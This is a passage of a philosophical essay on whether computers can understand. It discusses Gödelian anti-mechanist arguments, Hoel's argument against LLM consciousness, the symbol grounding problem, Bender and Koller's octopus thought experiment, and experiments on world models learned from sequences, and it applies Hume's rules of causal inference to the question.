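Critics can accept everything up to step 4, which is much the same as a conclusion Gödel reached himself. Koellner reports a proof of it from explicit assumptions. Step 5 is doubtful. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, objects that F needn't resemble a logic textbook. It might be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the brain, and nobody could see by inspection that they are valid. People can use a reliable method without being able to check it. For example, most of us recognise our friends' faces very reliably,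 but we couldn't write down the procedure, let alone prove that it works.

Neuroscientists might one day discover F by examining brains. Chalmers replies that they would then be relying on observation as well as on F. Someone could, without contradiction, learn from experiments that F is consistent and conclude that G(F) is true, even though she could never have reached that conclusion by mathematical reasoning alone.

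*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* also argues against Penrose that the method for constructing a Gödel sentence from a description of a system is itself an algorithm, so a machine can carry it out as well as a person can. The paper concludes from this that Penrose's argument must contain an error, but does not say where. A machine does seem able to write the sentence down, but Penrose could answer that a mathematician also knows the sentence is true. Whether she does depends again on whether she knows the system is consistent.

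### Gödel's cautious conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion about minds from his theorems than Lucas and Penrose did. In 1951 he concluded that either no machine can produce exactly the mathematical statements that people could in principle prove, or there are mathematical truths that people could never prove, or both.

Suppose some machine produces exactly what people can prove. If people can prove only truths, the machine is consistent, so there is a truth it can't produce. Since the machine matches people, they can't prove this truth either.

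Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and hoped that someone would prove it. But he saw that his theorems don't rule out a machine that exactly matches human mathematical ability, as long as people can't know for certain that everything it produces is correct. Paul Benacerraf later raised the same possibility in an influential reply to Lucas, suggesting that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one.

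Koellner tests the arguments by spelling out assumptions about an ideal mathematician. She knows every truth of elementary logic and everything that follows from what she knows, she is never wrong, and whenever she knows something she knows that she knows it. This is far more than any real person could manage, because most truths of logic contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. Koellner makes these assumptions for the benefit of Lucas and Penrose, since it should be easier to show that such a mathematician surpasses every machine. From them, together with standard principles about arithmetic and truth, the logician William Reinhardt was able to prove Gödel's two-part conclusion. But the assumptions exclude only one of these three claims:

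| Claim | Do the assumptions exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly what she can prove. | No |
| She knows that some machine does this. | No |
| There is a particular machine that she knows does this. | Yes |

The difference between the last two claims is easy to miss, and Koellner thinks it may have misled Lucas and Penrose. A detective can know that one of twelve guests took a necklace without knowing which one. Similarly, the ideal mathematician might know that she is equivalent to some machine, but she could never know which. Reinhardt proved the results about the first and last claims, and Timothy Carlson proved the one about the second.

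These results show that nobody can prove from these assumptions that people aren't machines, though they don't make it likely that people are. Koellner says it's hard to see what further assumptions Lucas and Penrose were relying on.

### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that Chalmers thinks most commentators missed. It doesn't require anyone to inspect F and see that it is sound. In Penrose (1996), a reply to nine critics, "I am F" is shorthand for the claim that F includes every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

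1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. If I add the statement "I am F" to F, I get a larger system, F′, which is also sound if the supposition is true.
3. So G(F′) is true, and F′ can't prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. F′ contains all my methods of proof as well as the statement "I am F", so F′ can prove G(F′).
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other system.

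Chalmers says that Penrose's argument avoids the obvious flaws of earlier versions, but he rejects its assumption that people can know for certain that their own reasoning is sound. He shows that this assumption leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that people are machines. Consider a sentence H that amounts to "I do not believe H". A careful reasoner can see that if she believed H, she would be wrong. She is certain that her beliefs are sound, so she concludes that she doesn't believe H. But that conclusion amounts to H, so she now believes H, which makes H false. Chalmers concludes that Penrose was wrong to blame the contradiction on the assumption that people are machines. Our reasoning may be sound, he says, but we can't be certain of it.

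Penrose replies that mathematicians surely do trust their methods of proof, and that they can do so safely if they limit the kinds of claims the methods cover. He restricts his argument to claims that a particular computation never stops. G(F′) is equivalent to such a claim, but "I do not believe H" isn't. He describes a system that answers only questions about whether computations stop, always answers correctly, and so could trust its own answers without contradiction.

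This reply shows that self-trust doesn't have to lead to paradox. But Penrose's example is an oracle that is correct by stipulation. The example doesn't show that mathematicians are like the oracle, and his argument also requires them to reason about what they can prove and whether it is true.

Logicians who have tried to formalise Penrose's argument have run into trouble. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that it seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, in which case its premises are inconsistent. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, finds no consistent theory that allows a straightforward formalisation. He constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but considers the resulting argument implausible.

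Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, uses a system called DTK, in which statements about truth and provability can apply to other statements of the same kind. Gödel's two-part conclusion is provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument is invalid there. Koellner also proves that DTK can neither prove nor refute either part of Gödel's conclusion on its own. Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, defend the two steps that Koellner rejects by interpreting the formulas in them as only about arithmetic. Even so, they find that the argument leaves open whether people surpass F or F surpasses people. If F surpasses people, no human could ever settle whether F is consistent. This result is close to Gödel's own conclusion in 1951.

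According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), most philosophers and logicians don't find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose fully convincing, but they disagree about what is wrong with them. This disagreement is unsurprising because the arguments combine several idealised assumptions about people, and a critic can reject any of them.

### Evidence about mathematicians

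Hume would have called Gödel's theorem a relation of ideas, since it follows from what formal systems are. The claim that people reason consistently, and can recognise whether any given system is consistent, is a matter of fact about people, so no proof about formal systems can establish it.

One way to test whether mathematicians can recognize consistency is to look at how well they have judged it so far. Their record is good but not perfect. In 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in the system Gottlob Frege had designed as a foundation for arithmetic. Frege had worked on the system for years without noticing it. A defender of the argument can call this a slip, but she then needs a way to distinguish slips from limits of the underlying ability that doesn't simply count every mistake as a slip.

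Even if mathematicians had correctly answered every question about consistency they had tried, this wouldn't show that they do something no machine could. They would have answered only finitely many questions, and a machine with the answers stored in it could give the same ones. Showing that no computation could do the same would require evidence about how people reach their answers, such as the discovery of a brain process that computers can't simulate and that mathematicians need for their work.

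Penrose thinks there is such a process. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he holds that consciousness must arise from quantum processes and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics. He suggests that the process involves quantum gravity in microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes inside cells. Experiments could support this claim, and Penrose says he has reasons for it besides Gödel's theorem. Chalmers thinks a reader who isn't convinced by the Gödel arguments has little reason to accept it.

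Even if Lucas and Penrose are right about mathematicians, it doesn't follow that computers can't understand anything. Lucas allows that people could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, though no machine could simulate all of it, so a computer that proves new theorems doesn't refute him. Most people couldn't tell whether a Gödel sentence was true, yet they understand long division, jokes and each other. A machine's failure to recognise that its own Gödel sentence is true is therefore no evidence that it doesn't understand these things.

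### Hoel's proof about language models

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025) offers a proof that current large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not conscious. The proof is not about understanding, and it applies only to models in their basic form, which don't change as people use them. Hoel leaves open whether a model could be conscious during training or if it learned continually.

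Hoel starts from the way scientists test theories of consciousness. They use a theory to predict a system's experience from its inner workings, then compare the prediction with what they infer from its behaviour, such as its reports. Hoel then replaces the language model with other systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs. Mathematicians have proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate the model's behaviour to any desired accuracy if the layer is wide enough. A lookup table, like Block's list of conversations, could then replace the network.

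Suppose a theory implies that the language model is conscious but the table isn't. The two behave identically, so scientists would infer the same about both, and Hoel counts the theory as falsified because its predictions change when the behaviour doesn't. Suppose instead that the theory implies that both are conscious. Hoel thinks it could then rely only on their inputs and outputs, which are also what scientists use to check it. No observation could count against such a theory, so he calls it trivial. He assumes that trivial theories are false and concludes that the model isn't conscious. He thinks the argument doesn't apply to people because they are always learning, and no fixed table can stand in for a system that learns.

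The blogger jacktlab objects in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* that the proof assumes two contested theories are false. One is illusionism, which the blogger describes as the view that consciousness is nothing more than what it does, such as causing people to report their experiences. The other is interactionist dualism, the view that a non-physical mind affects the brain. Hoel replied in the comments that both theories are extreme and that language models wouldn't be conscious under either. The blogger disagrees about dualism and thinks a non-physical mind could in principle affect a computer too.

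*Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, which the same blogger wrote as jackmastermind, questions Hoel's assumption that a system isn't conscious unless some falsifiable theory implies that it is. By that standard, the blogger says, language models don't compute either, because no falsifiable theory separates real cases of computation from the rest. This objection to the assumption seems right to me, since something can exist even if scientists can't test for it. Hoel says that anyone who rejects the assumption can restate his conclusion as the claim that no informative scientific theory could count these models as conscious. That version allows that a language model might be conscious even though no experiment could show it.

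## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

Hoel's proof concerns language models that have finished training, but another argument is about the training itself. A language model in the original sense is a program that learns only to predict text. Engineers show it billions of sentences and adjust it until it guesses the next word well. It never sees a dog or opens a window, so some linguists and computer scientists conclude that it can't learn what "dog" and "window" mean, however much text it gets.

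### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad named this worry the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition is made up of more words she doesn't know. She could memorise the whole book and still not know which word means "horse". Harnad proposed connecting some words directly to things, through an ability to recognise those things and act on them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from the words "striped horse".

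Müller thinks that several problems go by this name, and he separates a hard one from an easy one. The hard problem is to explain how physics gives rise to meaning at all. He counts the experience of understanding as part of what needs explaining, so solving this problem would also require explaining consciousness. The easy problem is to explain what meaning enables people to do and to reproduce those abilities in a machine. He thinks only the easy problem is urgent, and he would leave it to cognitive scientists.

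Müller also doubts that symbols can mean anything to a system without goals. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo had asked for a machine that acquires meanings without being given any, either at the start or later. Müller answers that a machine without goals can't use a symbol wrongly, so it can't get the meaning right either. In 2008 the roboticist Luc Steels announced that the grounding problem had been solved with robots that communicated about what their sensors detected. Müller replies that the programmers decided what counted as successful communication. But many human goals come from evolution, so it isn't obvious that a system's goals have to originate in the system.

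The best-known argument about text is mostly about the easy problem, because it predicts that machines will fail at something people can do.

### An octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between forms and communicative intents, which are what speakers use forms to convey. For example, the relation pairs the words "Open the window!" with the intention to get somebody to open a window. Understanding an utterance means working out the intent from the form.

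Bender and Koller distinguish what a speaker intends to communicate from conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever people use an expression. Conventional meaning isn't enough to understand the advice never to ask two China trips to the same party. The listener also has to realise that a "China trip" here is a person who has just come back from China. But both kinds of meaning connect words to something that isn't language, and Bender and Koller claim that it's impossible to learn either from text alone.

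They illustrate the claim with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the underwater cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at statistics, and in time he can predict how B will answer A. Then he cuts the cable and answers A himself.

While A only wants to chat about her day, O may well pass for B, since such replies don't depend on much outside the conversation. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he couldn't build it. But he has noticed that B often said "Cool idea, great job!" to similar messages, and A may be satisfied with that reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has grabbed some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender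 and Koller say that O would fail here, because the task requires connecting words with real objects. In their view, A made sense of O's earlier messages only because she assumed that somebody meant something by them.

Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a language model of the time, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give practical suggestions in response to such requests, but their training text includes a great deal about bears and sticks that A and B never discussed, and most of them have also been trained in other ways. Bender and Koller held that the amount of text makes no difference. If a system trained purely on text coped with the bear and with many other unfamiliar emergencies, that would refute their prediction about what such systems can do, but not their claim that the system has no communicative intents.

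### How much the definition contributes

The argument has four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language.
2. Training on text supplies only forms.
3. So the training data don't contain the relation.
4. So the system can't learn the relation from the data.

If we accept the definition, the first three steps are hard to reject. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because people often work out things that their evidence doesn't contain. A detective, for example, can estimate a burglar's height from his footprints. Bender and Koller describe the messages on the cable as a projection of A's and B's intents, but a projection can preserve a lot. A shadow loses an object's colour but may keep most of its outline. So they need a further premise, that text preserves too little for anyone to recover the meanings. This premise is about how much information texts carry,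 and it doesn't follow from the definition of "meaning".

Part of their support for it comes from studies of children. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned the name of an object from someone who was attending to it with them, but not from a voice behind a screen. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't pick up German. These studies are good evidence about how children learn, but they don't show that every learner needs shared attention. The Dutch result also suggests that grounding alone isn't enough, because television pairs speech with pictures.

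Bender and Koller's example of a programming language exposes another weakness in their argument. They imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing website GitHub, then asking it to run a program. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, so a model that has seen only code has never seen what the code means. But the inputs and outputs of many programs are themselves strings of characters, and in those cases more text could supply what the model lacks.

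Some of that text is already on GitHub in the form of unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the expected result for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn from these tests. They reply that a human developer would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret them, and that the tests would then give it "partial grounding" as well as form. But if ordinary text files can include partial grounding, the argument about pure form may not apply to the text that people write.

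The definition also affects what would count as evidence against the conclusion. In 2018 researchers built translation systems trained on texts in two languages without any paired translations. Bender and Koller say that such systems would seem to contradict their view if they became as accurate as those trained on pairs. They then suggest that this accuracy would instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They may be right about translation, but if every success at a task shows only that the task didn't require meaning, no test could count against their conclusion.

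The conclusion is that a certain kind of training won't produce a certain ability. Hume would have regarded this as a causal claim and asked which systems anyone had trained and what they could do. The conclusion is also about training, not computation as such. A computer that learned from cameras, or from talking to people about things in front of them both, would still be computing, and Bender and Koller call research on such training exciting. A human being who had learned everything from the telegraph would be in the same position as the octopus. So even if their argument succeeded completely, it wouldn't show that computation can't yield understanding.

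### A toy language, and a number nobody can find

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, replace the octopus thought experiment with a mathematical argument. They start from assertions in unit tests, which state that two expressions have the same value. Some English sentences also assert equivalence, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns". People mostly assert what they think is true, so a large body of text contains clues about which expressions are equivalent.

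To find out how much a perfect learner could learn from such clues, they give it better conditions than any real learner has. The learner can choose any two expressions and any surrounding text, ask whether the expressions have the same value there, and always get the right answer. It can ask any finite number of questions. It must then produce a representation of each expression. It succeeds if someone can tell from the representations alone whether two expressions have the same value in any context where both make sense.

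They prove that this is possible if the language is strongly transparent, which means that an expression has the same value wherever it makes sense. The numeral "8" in arithmetic is like this, but "she" in English isn't. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string with the same value.

A reader can do this by hand for a language of six expressions, built from the letters `k` and `m` and the sign `#`. Suppose the learner finds that `k#k` has the same value as `m`, that `k#m` has the same value as `m#k`, and that no other two expressions have the same value. The third column of the table gives each expression's representation.

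| Position | Expression | First match | If `k` = 1, `m` = 2 and `#` adds | If `k` = 2, `m` = 4 and `#` multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `k` | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | `m` | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | `k#k` | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | `k#m` | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | `m#k` | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | `m#m` | 6 | 4 | 16 |

The learner now knows every equality in the language, but the last two columns give two interpretations that fit all the answers. In one, `#` means "plus", and in the other it means "times". The learner couldn't decide between them by asking more questions of the permitted kind. Merrill and colleagues accept that a learner without grounding can't identify what words stand for. They ask only whether it could emulate understanding by getting the relations between expressions right.

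Their negative result is about languages that aren't strongly transparent. Imagine a family of programming languages that differ only in the value of a secret number *m*, which may be infinite. Each program sets a number *n* and defines an expression that is true if *n* is less than *m* and false otherwise. The learner must determine whether this expression has the same value as `True` in every program. Suppose it asks about *n* = 5, 40 and 100, and the answer is yes each time. The answer will always be yes if *m* is infinite, but *m* could also be 101, and then the answer for 101 would be no. Whenever the learner stops asking, *m* could be one more than the largest number it has tried, so no method works for every language in the family.

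This is a proof of impossibility, so no experiment could overturn it. It depends on *n* having no limit and on the learner making no mistakes. If nobody ever used a number above 1,000, there would be only 1,002 cases to tell apart, and ten well-chosen questions would be enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Merrill and colleagues say they haven't proved anything about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder.

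It's also doubtful that the learner's trouble comes from having only text. If it could run the programs and watch the results, which Bender and Koller said the Java model lacked, it would see "true" for 5, 40 and 100 but still not know the result for 101. Kripke's sceptic used the same kind of gap to ask whether a woman who had added only small numbers meant "plus" or "quus". Anyone who learns from finitely many cases faces this gap, with or without a body. Looking up the secret number would solve the problem, but so would reading it in a book.

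### What the context adds

A newer result concerns what a speaker means on a particular occasion. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, treat the intended meaning M, the utterance U and the context C as quantities that vary from one conversation to the next. They measure the listener's uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The uncertainty that remains after hearing the utterance has two parts:

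H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is what even someone who knew the context couldn't settle, and the second is what the context would settle. If there are *k* possible meanings, the chance *p* of recovering the right one from the utterance alone obeys

*p* ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(*p*)] ÷ log₂(*k* − 1),

where H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. Suppose a speaker leaves out a pronoun that is equally likely to be "I", "you" or "she". Three equal possibilities amount to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. A guess is right one time in three, and H₂(1/3) is 0.918 bits. The formula then gives 1 − (1.585 − 0.918) ÷ 1, which is 0.333, so no amount of training could improve on a guess.

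Mandarin speakers do leave out pronouns in this way. Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles, about a fifth of which lacked a pronoun, and trained a small network to recover the pronoun from the internal states of six existing models. They calculated that accuracy could reach at most about 93 per cent. A simple rule, which copied the pronoun when it was there and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85 per cent of the time, and none of the six models did much better. Three of the models had also been trained on images, but this gave them no advantage because they didn't see the television pictures that went with the lines.

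The theorem is sound, but it shows less about text than the title suggests. Cheng and Cotterell define the context as everything except the current utterance, including what people said earlier in the conversation. Those earlier remarks are text, so a language model that reads the whole dialogue has some of the context, and the limit for a single line doesn't apply to it. A fluent Mandarin speaker who read only one subtitle would face the same limit, and nobody would infer that she doesn't understand Mandarin.

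### Roles, communities and feedback

The toy language is a problem for Bender and Koller's opponents only if meaning requires reference. In 2022 the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill denied that it does. They argued that a word's meaning lies largely in its conceptual role, or how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts. This is a version of the internalist view that Searle had to reject. It is plausible for words like "aunt" or "postulate", since someone who knows that an aunt is a parent's sister knows most of what the word means, and text is full of such relations. It is less plausible for "red" or "coconut". Most people would say that someone who knew every relation but couldn't recognise a coconut had missed something.

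Bender and Koller reply that relations among forms are only a deeper kind of syntax, and that treating them as meaning ignores what people use language for. This disagreement is about the first step of their argument, and training another model can't settle it. But if a model had learned no conceptual roles, the question of whether those roles amount to meaning wouldn't yet arise.

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen treat reference as part of meaning and ask where it comes from. They draw on externalists such as Kripke and Putnam, who held that people can inherit reference from other speakers. A woman who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms, because she got the word from a community that includes people who can recognise them. The people who wrote a language model's training text have seen elms, so perhaps the model's word "elm"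 refers to elms for the same reason, and perhaps the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts although he has never seen one.

A critic can answer that the woman intends to use the word "elm" as other people do. A parrot that repeats the word also learned it from speakers, but few people would say that the parrot is talking about trees. Defenders of inherited reference therefore have to explain what makes someone a member of the language community rather than something that only repeats its words. Even if their explanation covers language models, it shows only that the models' words refer to things, not that the models have the corresponding abilities, since the octopus could refer to coconuts and still be unable to build the catapult.

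An easier reply is that engineers no longer train the best-known models on text prediction alone. Cheng and Cotterell point out that a later stage of training now routinely uses people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that this kind of feedback, together with tool use, can ground a program that has no body. They take grounding to be whatever ties symbols consistently to a reality outside them, which need not be physical. They imagine a program with the goal of earning money on the internet. It could write and sell small pieces of software, track which earned the most, and adjust its plans, with a human partner who only follows its instructions.

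Someone who prefers one answer to another shows the model which was more useful, but not what "coconut" refers to. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result gets the output that the Java model lacked. Bender and Koller accept that their argument doesn't apply to systems trained in these ways, though whether either kind of training is enough for understanding remains an open question. They had already excluded from its scope reading tests in which people label how two passages relate, because the labels carry information beyond form.

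### Moons, boards and made-up worlds

Step 4 of the argument suggests an experiment. Researchers can generate sequences from a small world whose rules they know, train a network to predict the sequences, and find out how much of the world it has recovered. Such experiments can test the premise that sequences preserve too little information about what produced them, but they can't show that the network's symbols refer to anything.

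In early experiments, several groups trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello without ever showing them a board. They then used a probe, a simple second program, to predict the positions of the pieces from a network's internal activity, and it often succeeded. This was evidence against the view that such networks learn only which symbols tend to follow which. Vafa, Chang and colleagues object in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) that a probe may find several descriptions of the board and can't show which of them the network uses.

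Their own test gives a trained network a new task. They assign 0 or 1 at random to each board position, train the network further on a few examples, and see how it generalizes from them. Two games can reach the same position by different moves. If the network relies on the position, it should give the same answer for both games and usually give different answers for different positions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, scored 0.703 for giving the same answer for the same position. An identical network that had never trained on Othello scored 0.708. For distinguishing different positions, the trained network scored 0.624 and the untrained one scored 0.843.

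Yet the trained networks' top prediction was a legal move at least about 90% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues had one of them reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but got the set of legal next moves right. It had apparently kept the distinctions that matter for the next move and dropped others. But positions that allow the same moves now can allow different ones later, so the lists of moves do contain evidence about the rest of the board. The networks' failure therefore reflects how they learned and doesn't show that the data contained too little information.

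The same team tested whether a network could learn Newton's law of gravitation from the orbits of planets. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. They then trained it further to give the force on a planet, which according to Newton is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. When they searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, none of which made physical sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the answers of a comparison network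 that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

This refutes the claim that a system must have found the law to predict so well. But it shows only that this network didn't find the law by learning to predict, so it can't establish that no network could.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the set-up was at fault. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary symbol, so the network started with no indication that neighbouring bins were close together. It never fully learned this, and a circular orbit reconstructed from its internal symbols looked like a fuzzy cloud. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates, added noise to the training examples so that small errors wouldn't build up, and limited the network's input to the most recent positions.

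The last change matters because Newton's law needs very little history. For positions at equal short intervals,

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × interval².

Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where gravity there produces an acceleration of 1 towards the sun. The planet is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 units of time ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). Gravity changes the first coordinate by −1 × 0.2² = −0.04, which gives the planet's actual next position, (0.980, 0.199). A network given a hundred earlier positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler did. Liu and colleagues report that their network did this when given many past positions, and that it came to represent the Newtonian forces when given only a few.

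One success is enough to refute the claim that a general-purpose network can never get from predicted positions to forces. But this success is limited, because the researchers knew which law they were hoping for when they chose the changes, and finding forces represented in a network doesn't show that it can use them in new tasks, which was Vafa's test. The result also doesn't settle what the numbers refer to. An electric charge attracted by an opposite charge obeys a law of the same form, so it could produce the same list of numbers if we ignore the radiation it gives off. Nothing in the list indicates that it is about planets, just as nothing in the toy language favoured "plus" over "times".

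Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, varied the training method but kept the underlying data the same. Each of their worlds has 1,024 states, a few actions that lead from one state to another, and a rule that it obeys. In one world, going forward and then right always leads to the same place as going right and then forward. Suppose a network has learned that forward leads from state 1 to state 0, that right leads from 0 to 2, and that right leads from 1 to 3. The rule then implies that forward leads from 3 to 2, even if the network has never seen that step. The researchers held back 5 per cent of the steps, all of which could be deduced from the rule and the remaining steps, and tested whether the network could supply them.

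Networks trained in the usual way, to predict each state from all the earlier ones, did no better than chance except in a trivial world where two actions were identical. They often behaved as if every world were like that one. The researchers then hid the states along the way, giving the network only the starting point and the list of actions, so that it had to work out the rest. On three kinds of rule, its accuracy on the missing steps rose to an average of 96 per cent. It never learned another kind, in which repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start. It also did worse when it had to infer one missing step before it could infer another. After training on paths of two actions, it got 95 per cent of the immediate inferences right but only 49 per cent of those that needed an extra stage. Training on paths of four actions raised its accuracy on the harder inferences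 to 95 per cent.

Detkov and Thomson tried something similar with existing language models, using facts about the families of 512 renamed people. One group of models trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and another on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", along with simple statements of who was whose parent. The researchers then asked about pairs of people who had never appeared with the word "grandparent". The second group identified grandparents correctly 73 per cent of the time, while the first did hardly better than chance. Neither group learned to infer "Ines's child is Dana" from "Dana's parent is Ines". This may be because parents often have several children. In a simpler test, even a 10 per cent chance of a second child cut accuracy from 99 to 63 per cent.

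These results show that training on sequences can teach a network something that isn't stated in them. They also count against using a system's data alone to infer what it can learn, since the same facts led to success or failure depending on how the researchers presented them. They don't show that the network knows which action is right and which is left. In the world where the two actions simply undo each other, swapping their names doesn't change the rule.

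The researchers trained networks on pictures to predict what a simulated agent would see next as it moved around a virtual house. When every view along the way was visible, the networks got about half of the missing steps right, only a little better than a crude method that shifted the previous picture sideways. When the views in between were hidden, they got 83 per cent right on steps that undo each other and 93 per cent on steps whose order doesn't matter. So pictures alone didn't make up for a poor training method, and if a text-trained network fails in the same way, its lack of anything but text may not be the cause.

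## What experience of brains and machines can show

If nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether running a program produces understanding, people will have to find out by experience, as they do with other causes. Hume, in *Of the Understanding*, the first book of the *Treatise*, says that merely considering two things can't show whether one causes the other. He then gives eight rules for judging causes by experience.

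### Hume's rules, and a dog that hears anger

Three of the rules do most of the work in an experiment:

- Agreement: if several different things have the same effect, the cause is something they have in common.
- Difference: if two similar things have different effects, the cause is something in which they differ.
- Variation in step: if an effect grows and shrinks with its supposed cause, each part of the cause produces part of the effect.

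Suppose several guests fall ill after a wedding. They chose different dishes, but all of them ate the mussels. Two sisters ate the same meal, except that only one ate the mussels, and only she is ill. The guests who ate the most mussels are the sickest. Each observation might be a coincidence, but together they are good evidence that the mussels caused the illness.

Hume warned that such rules are easy to invent but "extremely difficult in their application". Causes come mixed with circumstances that make no difference, and separating them takes new experiments. He expected this to be harder with minds than with bodies.

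Another of Hume's rules is that the same effect always comes from the same cause, so people can reason backwards from what they see. He uses this rule to argue that animals think and reason, which he thinks could hardly be more evident. People know from their own case that reason guides them when they avoid danger or seek pleasure. When they see animals do similar things for similar ends, they conclude that something similar goes on inside the animals. For example, a dog hears anger in his master's voice and expects a beating. If the beatings follow a different signal for a while, he comes to expect them after that signal instead.

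Hume thinks that a dog's reasoning is a habit formed by past experience, and that people's reasoning about causes is the same. So a follower of Hume can't dismiss a language model merely because it has learned from many examples what usually follows what, but she still needs some reason to think it understands.

### When only one side is in view

To find that two things regularly occur together, someone has to be able to observe both. Guests at a wedding, for example, can see who ate the mussels and who fell ill. A woman who understands a remark and answers it can observe her own understanding as well as the remark and the answer, but when her neighbour does the same, she observes only the remark and the answer. She could in principle inspect every state of a computer between input and output, but she still wouldn't observe whether it understood the remark, and nobody has ever observed this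 in any computer.

A person's own case is a small sample, but she can conclude from it fairly safely that her neighbour understands too. He has the same sort of brain, body and upbringing, so whichever of these produces her understanding, he has it as well. A dog shares fewer of these features. If a computer shares little with her except its answers, it matters a great deal which feature produces understanding. She can't learn this from her own case, because all the features have been present together in her.

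How serious this is depends on the kind of understanding in question. If understanding is the ability to use and explain words, nothing about it is hidden from observation. For example, a teacher can test whether a student or a program understands long division in this sense by setting unfamiliar problems and asking for an explanation.

Whether a machine's states are about anything is partly an empirical question. Externalists would look for causal connections between those states and things in the world, such as hamburgers, while internalists would look at how the states affect one another. Researchers can investigate both kinds of connection, but finding them doesn't show which theory of aboutness is right.

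The difficulty is greatest for conscious understanding. We judge other people's experiences by what they say and by their similarity to us, and a computer is much less similar to us.

### Numbing half a brain

Before operating on someone with severe epilepsy, surgeons may need to know which side of her brain handles language. To find out, a doctor can inject a barbiturate into the artery that supplies one side, a test the neurologist Juhn Wada introduced in the late 1940s. If that side handles language, as the left side does in most people, the patient typically stops speaking. For at least part of the next few minutes, she can't follow simple instructions, such as to point at the ceiling. She understands people again once the drug wears off. After an injection on the other side, she can usually still understand them.

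This is good evidence, by two of Hume's rules, that activity on the language side is a cause of her ability to understand speech. The patient, the drug and the instructions are the same on both occasions, and only the side differs. Her comprehension also returns as the drug clears. An injection on either side weakens the opposite arm, so weakness alone doesn't explain why she follows instructions after one injection and not the other.

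But the test doesn't show which aspect of that activity matters. The barbiturate strengthens inhibitory signals between neurons, so they fire less. This chemical change also interrupts any computation the tissue was carrying out. Searle can say that the neurons have temporarily lost their power to cause understanding, while a computationalist can say that a program has stopped running. Both would have predicted what happens to the patient. Strokes raise the same problem, since they destroy the tissue and its pattern of activity together.

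### Puzzles that machines can now solve

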